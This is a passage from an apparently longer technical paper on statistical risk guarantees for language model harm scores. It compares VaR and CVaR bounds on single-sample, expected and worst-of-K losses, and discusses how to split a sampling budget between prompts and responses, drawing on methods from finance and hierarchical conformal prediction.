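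| CVaR, maximum loss | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(M_K)\le\alpha$ | If each user prompt gets K responses and only the worst one counts, the most harmful 1−β share of these worst scores averages at most α. |

Suppose a service receives 10,000 user prompts a day, with β = 0.925 and α = 0.05. A VaR bound on the single-sample loss allows 750 responses a day, on average, to score above 0.05, and any of the prompts could have led to them. A VaR bound on the expected loss allows 750 user prompts whose responses score above 0.05 on average. A VaR bound on the maximum of ten responses allows 750 users to see at least one response above 0.05 if everybody asks for ten.

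Zollo and colleagues introduce their toxicity example as a limit on 92.5% "of generations" and later describe it as a limit on the loss for 92.5% "of the population". For the single-sample loss, the two phrases mean the same thing only if each member of the population is a user prompt paired with one response to it. A reader who takes the population to be user prompts, or users, will understand a different and often stronger claim. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which certifies how reliably one model judges another's outputs, avoids the ambiguity by defining its population as prompt-response pairs.

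### The mean is the same for single-sample and expected loss

For the mean, it makes no difference whether a developer scores one response or averages over all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar L(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[s(x,Y)\,\big|\,x\big]\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{x,Y}\big[s(x,Y)\big]$$

Averaging first over the responses to each user prompt and then over user prompts gives the same number as averaging over all cases at once. The mean is 0.02 for both losses in populations A and B. A bound on the mean from one response per user prompt is therefore also a bound on the mean expected loss.

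The maximum loss has a higher mean than the single-sample and expected losses (0.40 in population A with K = 25). The choice between those two matters only for risk measures that treat the tail differently from the rest of the distribution, such as VaR and CVaR.

### CVaR puts the three losses in order

For every population, every scorer, every level β and every K,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\bar L)\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L)\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(M_K)$$

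The left-hand inequality is less obvious. CVaR at β = 0.95 is the highest average loss over any 5% of the cases. For the single-sample loss, a case is a user prompt with one response, so the 5% can include a prompt's toxic responses and leave out its harmless ones. For the expected loss, a case is a user prompt with all its responses. Any selection of whole prompts is also possible under the single-sample loss, so the single-sample CVaR is at least as high. In population A, the worst 5% of single cases contains all the toxic responses (2% of the total) and harmless ones (3%), for an average loss of 0.40. Any 5% of user prompts has an average expected loss of 0.02.

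A short proof starts from a formula that Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024), in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*, state for expected shortfall, another name for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L)=\min_{t}\Big(t+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(L-t)^+\big]\Big)$$

Here $(L-t)^+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a threshold $t$, or 0 if it doesn't. The ten losses in the first section had a CVaR of 0.60 at β = 0.8. With $t$ = 0.05, two of them exceed $t$, by 0.25 and 0.85, so the average excess over all ten is 0.11 and the formula gives 0.05 + 0.11/0.2 = 0.60 again.

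Now fix a user prompt $x$ and a threshold $t$. The average of $s(x,Y)-t$ over the responses cannot be larger than the average of $(s(x,Y)-t)^+$, because replacing negative numbers by 0 never lowers an average. The average of $(s(x,Y)-t)^+$ also cannot be negative. Both facts together say that

$$\big(\bar L(x)-t\big)^+\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(s(x,Y)-t)^+\,\big|\,x\big]$$

which is Jensen's inequality for this convex function. Averaging both sides over user prompts shows that the expected loss has the smaller average excess over $t$. This is true for every $t$, so the whole expression in brackets is never larger for the expected loss, and neither is its minimum.

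The right-hand inequality requires only that a maximum is at least as large as each of its members. Because $M_K(x) \ge s(x,Y_1)$, the excess of $M_K(x)$ over any threshold is at least as large as that of $s(x,Y_1)$, which is a single-sample loss.

This proof relies on two properties that Mao and Wang (2019) name in *Risk Aversion in Regulatory Capital Principles*. A risk measure is monotone if a loss that is always at least as large as another has at least as high a risk. It has dilatation monotonicity if replacing a loss with its conditional expectation never raises the risk. Expected shortfall has both properties, while VaR has only the first.

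### Convex order

The relation between the expected and the single-sample loss is an instance of convex order, which compares two risks with the same mean by how spread out they are. Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) give an example with two people in *Comonotonic improvement under feasibility constraints*, a study of how insurers share losses. Each person loses 1 with probability one half, independently of the other. If they split the total equally, each pays 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The mean stays at 0.5 but the extremes become rarer, so sharing gives each person a smaller risk in convex order.

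*Convex Order Beyond Dimension One* (Guéant, 2026) defines a loss $X$ to be below a loss $Z$ in convex order if $\mathbb{E}[\phi(X)]\le\mathbb{E}[\phi(Z)]$ for every convex function $\phi$. A convex function curves upwards, so it penalises spread. Two of the equivalent conditions the paper lists matter here. The first is that $X$ and $Z$ have equal means and, at every level, the CVaR of $X$ is no higher than that of $Z$. The second, from Strassen's theorem, is that $Z$ has the same distribution as $X$ plus noise that averages to zero for each value of $X$.

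Sampling a response adds exactly this kind of noise:

$$s(x,Y)=\bar L(x)+\big[s(x,Y)-\bar L(x)\big]$$

The term in square brackets is the variation from sampling the response, and it averages to zero for each user prompt. So the expected loss is below the single-sample loss in convex order for any model and any scorer. The conclusion also extends beyond CVaR. Bäuerle and Müller (2005), in *Stochastic Orders and Risk Measures*, show that risk measures are consistent with convex order under weak regularity conditions, and Blier-Wong and Lauzier list several families that are. The maximum loss usually has a higher mean than these two losses, so convex order does not cover it.

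### How far apart the CVaRs can be

The single-sample CVaR is at most 1/(1−β) times the expected-loss CVaR, a factor of 20 at β = 0.95. This holds because the two losses have the same mean. The expected-loss CVaR is at least that mean, and the single-sample CVaR is at most that mean divided by 1−β, since losses are never negative. Population A reaches the limit, with a single-sample CVaR of 0.40 and an expected-loss CVaR of 0.02. In population B the two CVaRs are equal.

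For the maximum, note that the excess of the largest of K scores over $t$ is at most the sum of the K excesses. Putting the single-sample VaR in place of $t$ in the formula then gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(M_K)\;\le\;K\cdot\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L)$$

A developer who has certified a single-sample CVaR of 0.03 can therefore claim a CVaR of at most 0.30 for the worst of ten responses without generating more text. The inequality soon becomes useless for larger values. In population A, it gives a bound of 25 × 0.40 = 10, but no loss can exceed 1.

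### VaR does not

The following table gives VaR and CVaR at β = 0.95 for populations A and B, with K = 25 for the maximum.

| Loss | VaR in A | CVaR in A | VaR in B | CVaR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Single-sample | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Maximum of 25 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

The CVaR columns never fall from top to bottom, but the VaR column for A falls from 0.02 to 0 and then jumps to 1. The first value is 0.02 at any level because every user prompt in A has an expected loss of 0.02. The second is 0 at the 95% level because 98% of single responses have a loss of 0.

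The single-sample VaR can also be the larger of the two. If every user prompt draws a toxic response 10% of the time, only 90% of single responses have a loss of 0, so the single-sample VaR at 0.95 is 1. The expected loss is 0.1 for every prompt, so its VaR is also 0.1. In a population like A with a general toxicity rate $r$, the expected-loss VaR equals $r$, while the single-sample VaR jumps from 0 to 1 when $r$ passes 5%. A bound on one therefore gives no bound on the other at the same level.

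The gap between the single-sample VaR and the expected-loss VaR can cover most of the scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that 6% of user prompts always draw a toxic response and the rest never do, so every version of the VaR is 1. A new system prompt then lowers the toxicity rate for those user prompts from 100% to 80%. The overall toxicity rate falls only from 6% to 4.8%, but the single-sample VaR falls from 1 to 0, so the system prompt passes any limit α on it. The expected-loss VaR falls only to 0.8, the rate at which those user prompts still draw toxic responses. The single-sample CVaR is 0.96, so the system prompt would fail any CVaR limit below that.

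VaR preserves only half of the ordering. Because VaR is monotone, the VaR of the maximum loss is never below that of the single-sample loss, but it can be below that of the expected loss. For example, if every user prompt has a 0.1% chance of a toxic response, only about 2.5% of user prompts give one in 25 draws. The 95% VaR of the maximum loss is then 0, while that of the expected loss is 0.001.

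VaR has the same weakness in financial regulation. In the example with two people, the VaR at β = 0.5 is 0 for someone who bears their own loss and 0.5 for someone who shares, although sharing is safer. Blier-Wong and Lauzier cite Weber's finding that a firm under Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, can shrink its VaR capital requirement almost to zero by splitting into enough subsidiaries. They also cite Bernard and Tian's result that an insurer with a VaR ceiling does best to insure itself against moderate losses and leave the largest ones uncovered. The revised Basel III rules for banks' trading desks have replaced a VaR ceiling with expected shortfall at 97.5%. A developer who picks system prompts by VaR alone has a similar incentive to neglect the most severe harms, since scores of 0.06 and 1 count the same beyond the quantile.

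### From a share of responses to a share of user prompts

Most readers of a guarantee want to know about user prompts, and a single-sample VaR bound gives them some of that information. If a response counts as harmful when it scores above the limit α, a bound with β = 0.925 means that at most 7.5% of single responses are harmful. The harmful rate is the average of the exceedance probability $p(x)$ over the population.

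Markov's inequality limits how many members of a population can be far above its average. If more than 15% of user prompts had $p(x)$ of at least one half, they alone would push the rate of harmful responses above 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%. So at most 15% of user prompts have an even chance or worse of a harmful response. In general, the share of user prompts with $p(x)\ge q$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{q}$$

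At most 8.3% of user prompts can draw a harmful response at least nine times out of ten, and at most 7.5% can do so every time. The inequality is much weaker for small $q$. Up to 75% of user prompts could have a 10% chance of a harmful response, and all of them could have a 7.5% chance.

The same rate limits how often a user who samples repeatedly gets a harmful response. If exactly 7.5% of responses are harmful, the concavity argument from the previous section shows that the share of user prompts that give at least one harmful response in ten draws lies between 7.5% and $1-0.925^{10}$, or about 54%. More generally, a single-sample VaR bound at level β is also a maximum-loss VaR bound over $K$ draws at level $\beta^K$, with the same α. The opening guarantee at 92.5% therefore implies a guarantee at 45.9% for the worst of ten responses.

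These two worst cases cannot occur together. If 15% of user prompts each have a 50% chance of a harmful response, then the others have no chance of one, and ten draws per user prompt produce at least one harmful response for about 15% of user prompts. If ten draws produce at least one for 54% of user prompts, then every user prompt has a 7.5% chance and none is near 50%. A developer with only one response per user prompt cannot tell which case applies, and has to allow for each when answering the question for which it is the worst case.

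### The two-level claim

A claim that treats user prompts and responses separately has two shares in it: for at least a share η of user prompts, at least a share 1−q of responses are acceptable. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big(p(x)\le q\big)\ge\eta$$

With η = 95% and q = 2%, an operator would know that, for at least 95% of user prompts, each response has at least a 98% chance of being safe, however often users repeat the prompt.

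Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the same idea for rare failures, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They call $p(x)$ the elicitation probability and define the behaviour frequency as the share of user prompts whose elicitation probability is above a threshold, which is one minus the η of a two-level claim. Their aggregate risk is a single-sample quantity, the chance of at least one failure when each of n user prompts gets one response. For 100 user prompts, the aggregate risk averages 87% in both A and B, but the behaviour frequency at a threshold of one half is 0 in A and 2% in B.

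A two-level claim implies a single-sample bound. If 95% of user prompts have at least 98% acceptable responses (η = 95%, q = 2%), then at least 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of all responses are acceptable. Conversely, by Markov's inequality, a single-sample bound implies this two-level claim only if it limits harmful responses to at most 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of all responses. To show that with 95% confidence, a developer needs 2,995 user prompts with one response each, none of them harmful. If one response is harmful, the developer needs about 4,740 prompts.

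This limitation comes from seeing only one response per user prompt, not from Markov's inequality. In another population, 10% of user prompts have a 20% chance of a toxic response and the others have none. Its overall rate is 2%, so its single-sample losses have the same distribution as those of A and B. The two-level claim is true in A and B but false here, because only 90% of user prompts meet the condition. A method that uses one response per user prompt therefore can't certify the claim for A without also wrongly certifying it for this population.

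A VaR bound on the maximum loss does better. If at least a share β of user prompts produce K acceptable responses in a row, the share with $p(x)>q$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-(1-q)^K}$$

by the same reasoning, because a user prompt with a high $p(x)$ is unlikely to get through K draws without a harmful response. The table gives the share of user prompts that each bound at β = 0.95 certifies as having at most a given chance of a harmful response.

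| VaR bound at β = 0.95 on | $p(x)\le$ 2% | $p(x)\le$ 10% | $p(x)\le$ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample loss | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Maximum of 10 | 73% | 92% | 95% |
| Maximum of 25 | 87% | 95% | 95% |

The bounds in the lower rows are stronger partly because they are harder to obtain. Population A satisfies the single-sample bound by a wide margin but fails the maximum-of-25 bound, because 40% of its user prompts give a toxic response within 25 draws.

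A VaR bound on the expected loss gives a two-level claim if the scorer marks responses only as harmful or harmless. The expected loss is then $p(x)$, and a VaR of at most 0.02 at β = 0.95 is the claim with η = 95% and q = 2%. With graded scores, the bound doesn't give this claim, because the average score doesn't determine how often responses exceed the limit α. For example, a user prompt with an average score of about 0.05 may get the top score of 1 in 5% of draws and 0 in the rest. It may instead get 0.0501 in 99% of draws and 0 in the rest, so that nearly every response is above a limit of α = 0.05 although the average is below it. A developer who wants the two-level claim should therefore convert each score to 0 or 1, by comparing it with α, before averaging.

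Jones and colleagues try to predict the VaR of the expected loss at levels so high that few data sets reach them. They measure $p(x)$ on a small evaluation set, transform the values with a double logarithm, fit a straight line through the ten largest and extend it. When they used 900 user prompts to forecast the largest $p(x)$ among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A distribution-free bound at the corresponding level would need about 270,000 user prompts even if all of them were harmless. Jones and colleagues need fewer because they assume the tail has a particular shape. In their tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts fell below the true value 34% of the time, while a guarantee with δ = 0.05 would allow at most 5%.

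### Which bounds imply which

The implications between the six guarantees follow from three facts: VaR never exceeds CVaR at the same level, CVaR preserves the full ordering of the losses, and VaR preserves only the ordering between the single-sample and maximum losses. The table lists which other guarantees each one implies at the same β and α.

| If this bound holds | these also hold | these need not hold |
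|---|---|---|
| CVaR, maximum loss | the other five | none |
| CVaR, single-sample loss | VaR, single-sample loss; VaR and CVaR, expected loss | VaR and CVaR, maximum loss |
| CVaR, expected loss | VaR, expected loss | the other four |
| VaR, maximum loss | VaR, single-sample loss | the other four |
| VaR, single-sample loss | none | the other five |
| VaR, expected loss | none | the other five |

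These relations hold between true population values, so whenever the bound on the left is correct, the statements in the middle column are too. The developer can therefore make several claims at the same confidence level without further correction.

The second row is the useful one in practice. A developer who samples one response per user prompt and certifies a CVaR of at most α has also shown that a share β of user prompts have an expected loss of at most α. A single-sample VaR bound does not show this. However, a small α is hard to certify because a distribution-free CVaR bound has a floor even when no calibration response is harmful. For a pass/fail scorer, the single-sample CVaR is the rate of harmful responses divided by 1−β, as long as that rate is below 1−β. Requiring this CVaR to be at most q is therefore no easier to meet than the condition from Markov's inequality, because the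 two conditions are the same.

### When one response per user prompt is enough

The single-sample loss supports the fewest claims about individual user prompts, but it needs only one response and one score per prompt. A calibration set of 3500 user prompts therefore needs 3500 responses and 3500 scores, compared with 87,500 of each for the maximum over 25 responses. If the developer can generate and score only a fixed number of responses, the single-sample loss lets them use a new user prompt for every response, and the margin of the bound depends on the number of user prompts.

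The bound also requires no knowledge of the model's internals or of how its responses vary between draws. It is valid as long as the developer samples user prompts independently and calibrates on the product as deployed. The certificates in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* rest on the same condition. The generating system may combine several models, and the sample may contain adversarial and multi-turn conversations, but the developer has to compute a new certificate after any change that alters the distribution of prompt-response pairs.

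The single-sample loss best fits a service that answers each user prompt once, such as a tool that drafts one reply to each incoming email. The pairs of user prompt and response are then all of the service's traffic, so their CVaR is the average harm of the worst replies that people receive. An expected-loss bound would also count replies that the service could have sent but didn't.

The fit becomes worse when users can regenerate. Suppose that everyone who gets a toxic reply asks for one more. Of every 100 user prompts in population B, two give a toxic reply and then a second one, so 4 of 102 responses are toxic, or 3.9%. In population A, the two users who regenerate almost always get a harmless reply, and the rate stays at 2%. Calibrating only on first responses would give 2% for both. The developer can fix this by drawing calibration cases at random from the log of all responses, counting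 each regeneration as another arrival of the same user prompt. The single-sample bound then covers the share of harmful responses in actual traffic, as long as users' retrying habits stay the same.

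## Estimating a user prompt's average or worst loss from a few responses

A developer can only estimate the expected loss of a user prompt, by averaging the scores of K sampled responses:

$$\bar L_K(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s(x,Y_k)$$

This K-response average varies from run to run, so it has its own distribution. A developer who computes one average for each of n independent user prompts can sort the n averages and apply the usual quantile and CVaR bounds. The resulting guarantee applies to K-response averages. For example, a VaR bound with K = 10, β = 0.95 and α = 0.05 means that if the model answers each user prompt ten times, the ten scores average at most 0.05 for at least 95% of user prompts.

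Dropping the "ten times" and reading this as a claim about the expected loss makes no difference for the mean. For CVaR it errs on the safe side, but for VaR it can turn a true guarantee into a false one.

### CVaR errs on the safe side

For a fixed user prompt, the K-response average is the expected loss plus sampling noise that averages to zero. By the convex-order argument of the previous section, its CVaR is therefore at least that of the expected loss. To see that the gap narrows as K grows, sample K+1 responses and delete one at random. The average of the remaining K scores is the average of all K+1 plus noise that again averages to zero, so it has the higher CVaR of the two. Hence

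$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\bar L)\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\bar L_{K+1})\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\bar L_K)\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L)$$

In population A, where every user prompt has a 2% chance of a toxic response, 82% of user prompts give no toxic response in ten draws, about 17% give one, and 1.6% give two or more. The worst 5% of ten-response averages come from that 1.6% and some of the user prompts with one toxic response, and their mean is 0.13.

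| K | CVaR of the K-response average at β = 0.95, population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.092 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.40 |
| no limit (expected loss) | 0.02 | 0.40 |

A bound of α on the CVaR of the K-response average is therefore also a valid bound on the CVaR and VaR of the expected loss. However, the bound is loose in populations like A, where the excess over 0.02 falls from 0.11 at K = 10 to 0.034 at K = 100, so ten times as many responses reduce it by a factor of only about three.

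### VaR can come out too low

In population A, every quantile of expected loss, including the median, is 0.02. The median ten-response average is 0, because 82% of user prompts give no toxic response in ten draws. A developer can therefore truthfully certify a bound of 0 on the median average for K = 10, but 0 would be false as a bound on the median expected loss.

The error can be much larger, and it also occurs at the levels harm guarantees use. Suppose that 6% of user prompts have a 15% chance of a toxic response and the rest have none. Ten responses to a risky user prompt will all be non-toxic about 20% of the time, so only 4.8% of user prompts have a ten-response average above 0. The 95% VaR of the average is then 0, but the 95% VaR of the expected loss is 0.15.

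The developer can repair the claim by weakening it. If a user prompt has an expected loss of at least α + t, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its K-response average still comes out at α or below to $e^{-2Kt^2}$. So if the K-response average has a VaR of at most α at level β, the share of user prompts with an expected loss of α + t or more is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-e^{-2Kt^2}}$$

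For β = 0.95 and K = 10, this means that at most 9.1% of user prompts exceed α by 0.2, and at most 28% exceed it by 0.1. With K = 100, at most 5.8% exceed it by 0.1.

### The same bias in finance

Banks face the same problem when they estimate how much a portfolio of derivatives could lose. A bank simulates many market scenarios and then, within each scenario, simulates future cash flows to estimate the portfolio's value. Each scenario corresponds to a user prompt, and each cash-flow simulation to a response. *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (Gordy and Juneja, 2008) calculates the error in the estimated risk when the bank runs only a few simulations per scenario.

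They found that the bias in the probability of a large loss, in VaR and in CVaR shrinks in proportion to 1/K. For CVaR, their calculation comes to the following in the notation used here, with $v$ for the VaR of the expected loss at level β:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\bar L_K)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(\bar L)\;\approx\;\frac{f(v)\,\sigma^2(v)}{2(1-\beta)K}$$

$f(v)$ is the density of user prompts whose expected loss is near $v$, and $\sigma^2(v)$ is the average variance of their scores from one response to the next. Neither can be negative, so the bias is always upwards. The direction of the bias in VaR depends on whether $f(v)\sigma^2(v)$ rises or falls at the threshold. Gordy and Juneja expect an upward bias in practice, since densities usually fall in the tail.

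In their example with normally distributed losses, 32 simulations per scenario gave an estimate of 1.09% for a probability that was really 1%. A jackknife could remove nearly all of this error. It doubles the estimate from all 32 simulations and subtracts the average of the estimates from each half. The correction made the result for a single scenario about 23% noisier. It also removes the safety margin, because the corrected figure can fall on either side of the truth. Someone who wants a guarantee may prefer the uncorrected CVaR, whose error has a known direction.

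The 1/K rate assumes that losses have a smooth density, an assumption a harm scorer can easily violate. In population A, all user prompts have the same expected loss, and the excess shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ instead. The population with 6% risky user prompts isn't smooth either, and its VaR bias is downward. The direction of the CVaR bias doesn't depend on this assumption.

### What K responses can show about the spread of risk

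Two responses per user prompt are enough to tell populations A and B apart. In B the two responses are always both toxic or both harmless, whereas in A about 3.9% of user prompts give one of each. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) makes the same point with coins. If someone flips each of many coins twice, and a quarter land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times and half land one of each, then nearly all the coins must be fair. This works even though one can learn almost nothing about any single coin from two flips.

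The same reasoning has a limit when each user prompt gets only two responses. Suppose that in population C, 25% of user prompts never give a harmful response and 75% give one 20% of the time. In population D, 75% of user prompts give a harmful response 10% of the time and 25% give one 30% of the time. With two responses per user prompt, both populations produce two harmful responses for 3% of user prompts, one for 24% and none for 73%. No analysis of such data can tell the populations apart, however many user prompts the developer collects. Yet 75% of user prompts in D have an exceedance probability of at most 10%, compared with 25% in C. With 25 responses per user prompt, 95% of user prompts in D would give at least one harmful response, compared with 75% in C.

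Tian and colleagues explain why. With K pass/fail responses per user prompt, the distribution of the data depends only on the first K moments of the exceedance probability $p$, which are the population averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^K$. C and D have the same average of $p$ (0.15) and of $p^2$ (0.03), but different averages of $p^3$ (0.0060 and 0.0075). A third response per user prompt would make them distinguishable in principle, but telling them apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take roughly 15,000 user prompts.

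Tian and colleagues measure the error of a reconstructed distribution by the average distance its probabilities would have to move to match the true distribution. If the developer uses each user prompt's observed share of harmful responses, this error is of order $1/\sqrt{K}$ in the worst case. They instead estimate the moments and then search for a distribution that fits them, which reduces the error to order 1/K. They also prove that for every method there is some population where the expected error exceeds 1/(4K), even with unlimited user prompts. For K = 10 that bound is 0.025, which is higher than the toxicity rate of population A.

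Their guarantee contains a term that grows like $3^K$ and shrinks only with $1/\sqrt{n}$. At K = 10 and n = 3500 the term is far above 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) shows that the standard maximum-likelihood estimate also achieves error of the best possible order when K is below a constant times log n. Both methods are useful for describing how risk varies across user prompts, but at ordinary sample sizes neither can replace a bound with a stated δ.

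The moments also determine what a developer can infer about the worst of many responses after sampling only a few. The share of user prompts with at least one harmful response in J draws is the population average of $1-(1-p)^J$, which depends on the first J moments. A developer with K responses per user prompt can therefore estimate this share without bias for any J up to K, but for larger J the data determine only a range. The concavity argument gives the upper end of that range. If a share β of user prompts give no harmful response in K draws, at least $\beta^{J/K}$ give none in J draws. For C and D, this means at least 2% of user prompts give no harmful response in 25 draws, while the true shares are 25% and 5%.

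### Why nK scores are not nK independent cases

A developer who has ten scores for each of 1000 user prompts may be tempted to treat them as 10,000 observations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula that shows what goes wrong. The squared standard error of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the expected loss across user prompts and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance of the score among responses to the same user prompt. Sampling more responses reduces only the second term.

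Populations A and B have the same total variance, 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, but it is all within user prompts in A and all between them in B. With n = 1000 and K = 10, the standard error is 0.0014 in A and 0.0044 in B. The pooled calculation, √(0.0196/10,000), gives 0.0014 for both. This is correct for A but less than a third of the correct value for B, where all ten responses to a user prompt have the same loss, so the last nine add no information.

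Miller recommends averaging the K scores for each question and computing the standard error from the n averages, which gives the right answer in both populations. He also describes clustered standard errors, which add the products of deviations within each group to the naive variance. If the scores in a group are unrelated, these products roughly cancel, and if the scores are identical, the whole group counts as one observation. He tested the correction on evaluations of Anthropic's models with grouped questions, such as several questions about one passage. The clustered standard error was 1.1 times the naive one on one reading test, 1.9 times on a set of mathematics problems translated into many languages, and 3.05 times on another reading test.

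Quantile bounds have the same problem, as the greedy-decoding example in the first section showed. If each of 1000 user prompts has its own score, repeated ten times, and the developer counts 10,000 independent cases, the best single-position bound on the 92.5% quantile at 95% confidence is the 9294th smallest score. That is the 930th smallest of the 1000 distinct scores. With only 1000 independent observations, it falls below the true quantile about 29% of the time, not the 5% the developer would report.

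The extra responses can still help with a single-sample guarantee. For a limit α fixed in advance, the developer computes the share of each user prompt's K responses that score above α. These n shares are independent numbers between 0 and 1, and their expected value is the overall rate of harmful responses, which a single-sample VaR bound at β = 0.925 limits to 7.5%. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality depends on n but not K, so extra responses don't shrink it, but a bound that adapts to the observed variance gets tighter with them in populations like A.

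Lowering the temperature would also shrink the variance within user prompts, but Miller warns against it. His example is a true/false test in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Greedy decoding raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4 and multiplies the variance between questions by about five. A developer who lowered the temperature only for testing would get a precise estimate for a system that behaves differently from the one users get.

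### Methods for grouped data

Statisticians call data like these hierarchical because groups are sampled first, and then observations are sampled within each group. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) gives the example of a medical database with several measurements per patient, and compares ways of predicting a measurement for a patient outside the database.

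The simplest valid method keeps one randomly chosen measurement per patient, which for harm scores is the single-sample loss. Its coverage is exact for any number of patients, but it wastes data, and a different random choice gives a different answer. Dunn and colleagues therefore also repeat the selection many times and average the resulting p-values. This averaging lowers the guarantee for a nominal 95% prediction set to 90%, although its actual coverage is close to 95%. Averaging the patients' own distributions instead gives smaller sets, but their coverage is guaranteed only as the number of patients goes to infinity. Dunn and colleagues also tried combining a separate prediction set for each patient, but the result was too conservative.

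*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) presents a method that uses every measurement and keeps an exact finite-sample guarantee. The method gives every group the same total weight, splits that weight equally among the group's measurements, and adds one extra group with infinite scores to stand for the unseen case. For 1000 user prompts with ten responses each and a target of 92.5%, the threshold is the 9260th smallest of the 10,000 scores. Ordinary conformal prediction, which treats the scores as independent, would use the 9251st.

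The correction is only nine places because Lee and colleagues give a weaker kind of guarantee. Under it, a response to a new user prompt falls below the threshold with probability 92.5% on average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Dependence between responses hardly changes that average, but it does change how much the coverage varies from one calibration set to another. A guarantee with a stated δ must allow for this variation, so a developer can't use this threshold in place of a bound of the form $\mathbb{P}_S(R\le\alpha)\ge 1-\delta$.

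Lee and colleagues also give a method for repeated measurements that controls the second moment of the miss rate across groups instead of only its average. In terms of harm, the second moment is the average of $p(x)^2$, the chance that two responses to the same user prompt are both harmful. It gives much more information about individual user prompts than the average of $p(x)$ does. If the average of $p(x)$ is 2%, Markov's inequality allows up to 20% of user prompts to have a 10% chance of a harmful response. If the average of $p(x)^2$ is 0.0004, as in population A, it allows at most 4%. In their simulations, the stronger guarantee kept miss rates low across groups, but the prediction sets were wider when the underlying model was poorly calibrated.

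### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can generate and score at most 10,000 responses. The table compares three ways to use them. Its last column gives the lowest CVaR at β = 0.95 that any distribution-free method can certify with 95% confidence, even if all the sampled responses are harmless.

| User prompts × responses | Standard error of the mean, A | Standard error of the mean, B | CVaR of the K-response average, A | Lowest certifiable CVaR |
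|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 × 1 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.40 | 0.006 |
| 1000 × 10 | 0.0014 | 0.0044 | 0.13 | 0.060 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.0014 | 0.014 | 0.054 | 0.59 |

For the mean and the single-sample loss, the best choice is to sample one response to each of 10,000 user prompts. This is never worse than the alternatives, and the developer doesn't need to know whether the population resembles A or B.

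A valid bound on the CVaR of the expected loss can't reliably lie below either of the last two columns, so the developer has to balance them. In population A, the bound is at least 0.40 with one response per user prompt and at least 0.59 with a hundred, while ten responses allow a bound somewhat above 0.13. In population B, sampling more than once per user prompt has no benefit.

Nested simulation in finance requires a similar compromise, because the number of inner samples determines the bias and the number of scenarios determines the variance. Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2011), in *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation*, show that using equal numbers of scenarios and inner samples per scenario is inefficient, since the variance then far outweighs the squared bias. The best uniform split of $k$ samples uses on the order of $k^{2/3}$ scenarios and $k^{1/3}$ inner samples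 per scenario. In Gordy and Juneja's example, the best split of 1024 samples uses fewer than 6 inner samples in each of more than 165 scenarios. When they multiplied the budget by 64, the best number of inner samples quadrupled and the number of scenarios grew sixteenfold.

These figures treat a new scenario as free. User prompts may be expensive, for instance if the developer needs consent to use them or pays people to write them. If a new user prompt costs $c_x$ and a response costs $c_y$ to generate and score, minimising the standard error of the mean gives

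$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{c_x}{c_y}\cdot\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}}$$

Miller works through a pass/fail test in which the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the variance within questions is twice the variance between them. For a fixed set of questions, collecting two answers to each instead of one cuts the squared standard error by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. If a new question cost as much as eight answers, four answers per question would be best.

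Broadie and colleagues improve on the uniform split with an algorithm that repeatedly adds a sample to the scenario where it is likely to change the risk estimate most, typically one near the loss threshold. In their experiments, it did up to a hundred times better than competing methods. Using it for a harm guarantee is risky because the number of responses to one user prompt would depend on the scores of the others, so the n losses would no longer be independent. A rule that looks only at each user prompt's own scores avoids this but creates a bias. Suppose a user prompt keeps its average when the first few responses look harmless and gets more draws when they look harmful. The extra draws tend to lower averages that are too high by chance, but averages that are too low by chance are left uncorrected. The averages then tend to be lower than the expected loss, and their CVaR no longer errs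 on the safe side.

For the maximum loss, a developer cannot choose K, because the claim specifies how many responses the maximum covers. With 10,000 responses in total, a developer who wants to certify the worst of 25 responses can test only 400 user prompts. The DKW margin is then 6.1 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 10,000 user prompts with one response each.

### Bounds for one fixed user prompt

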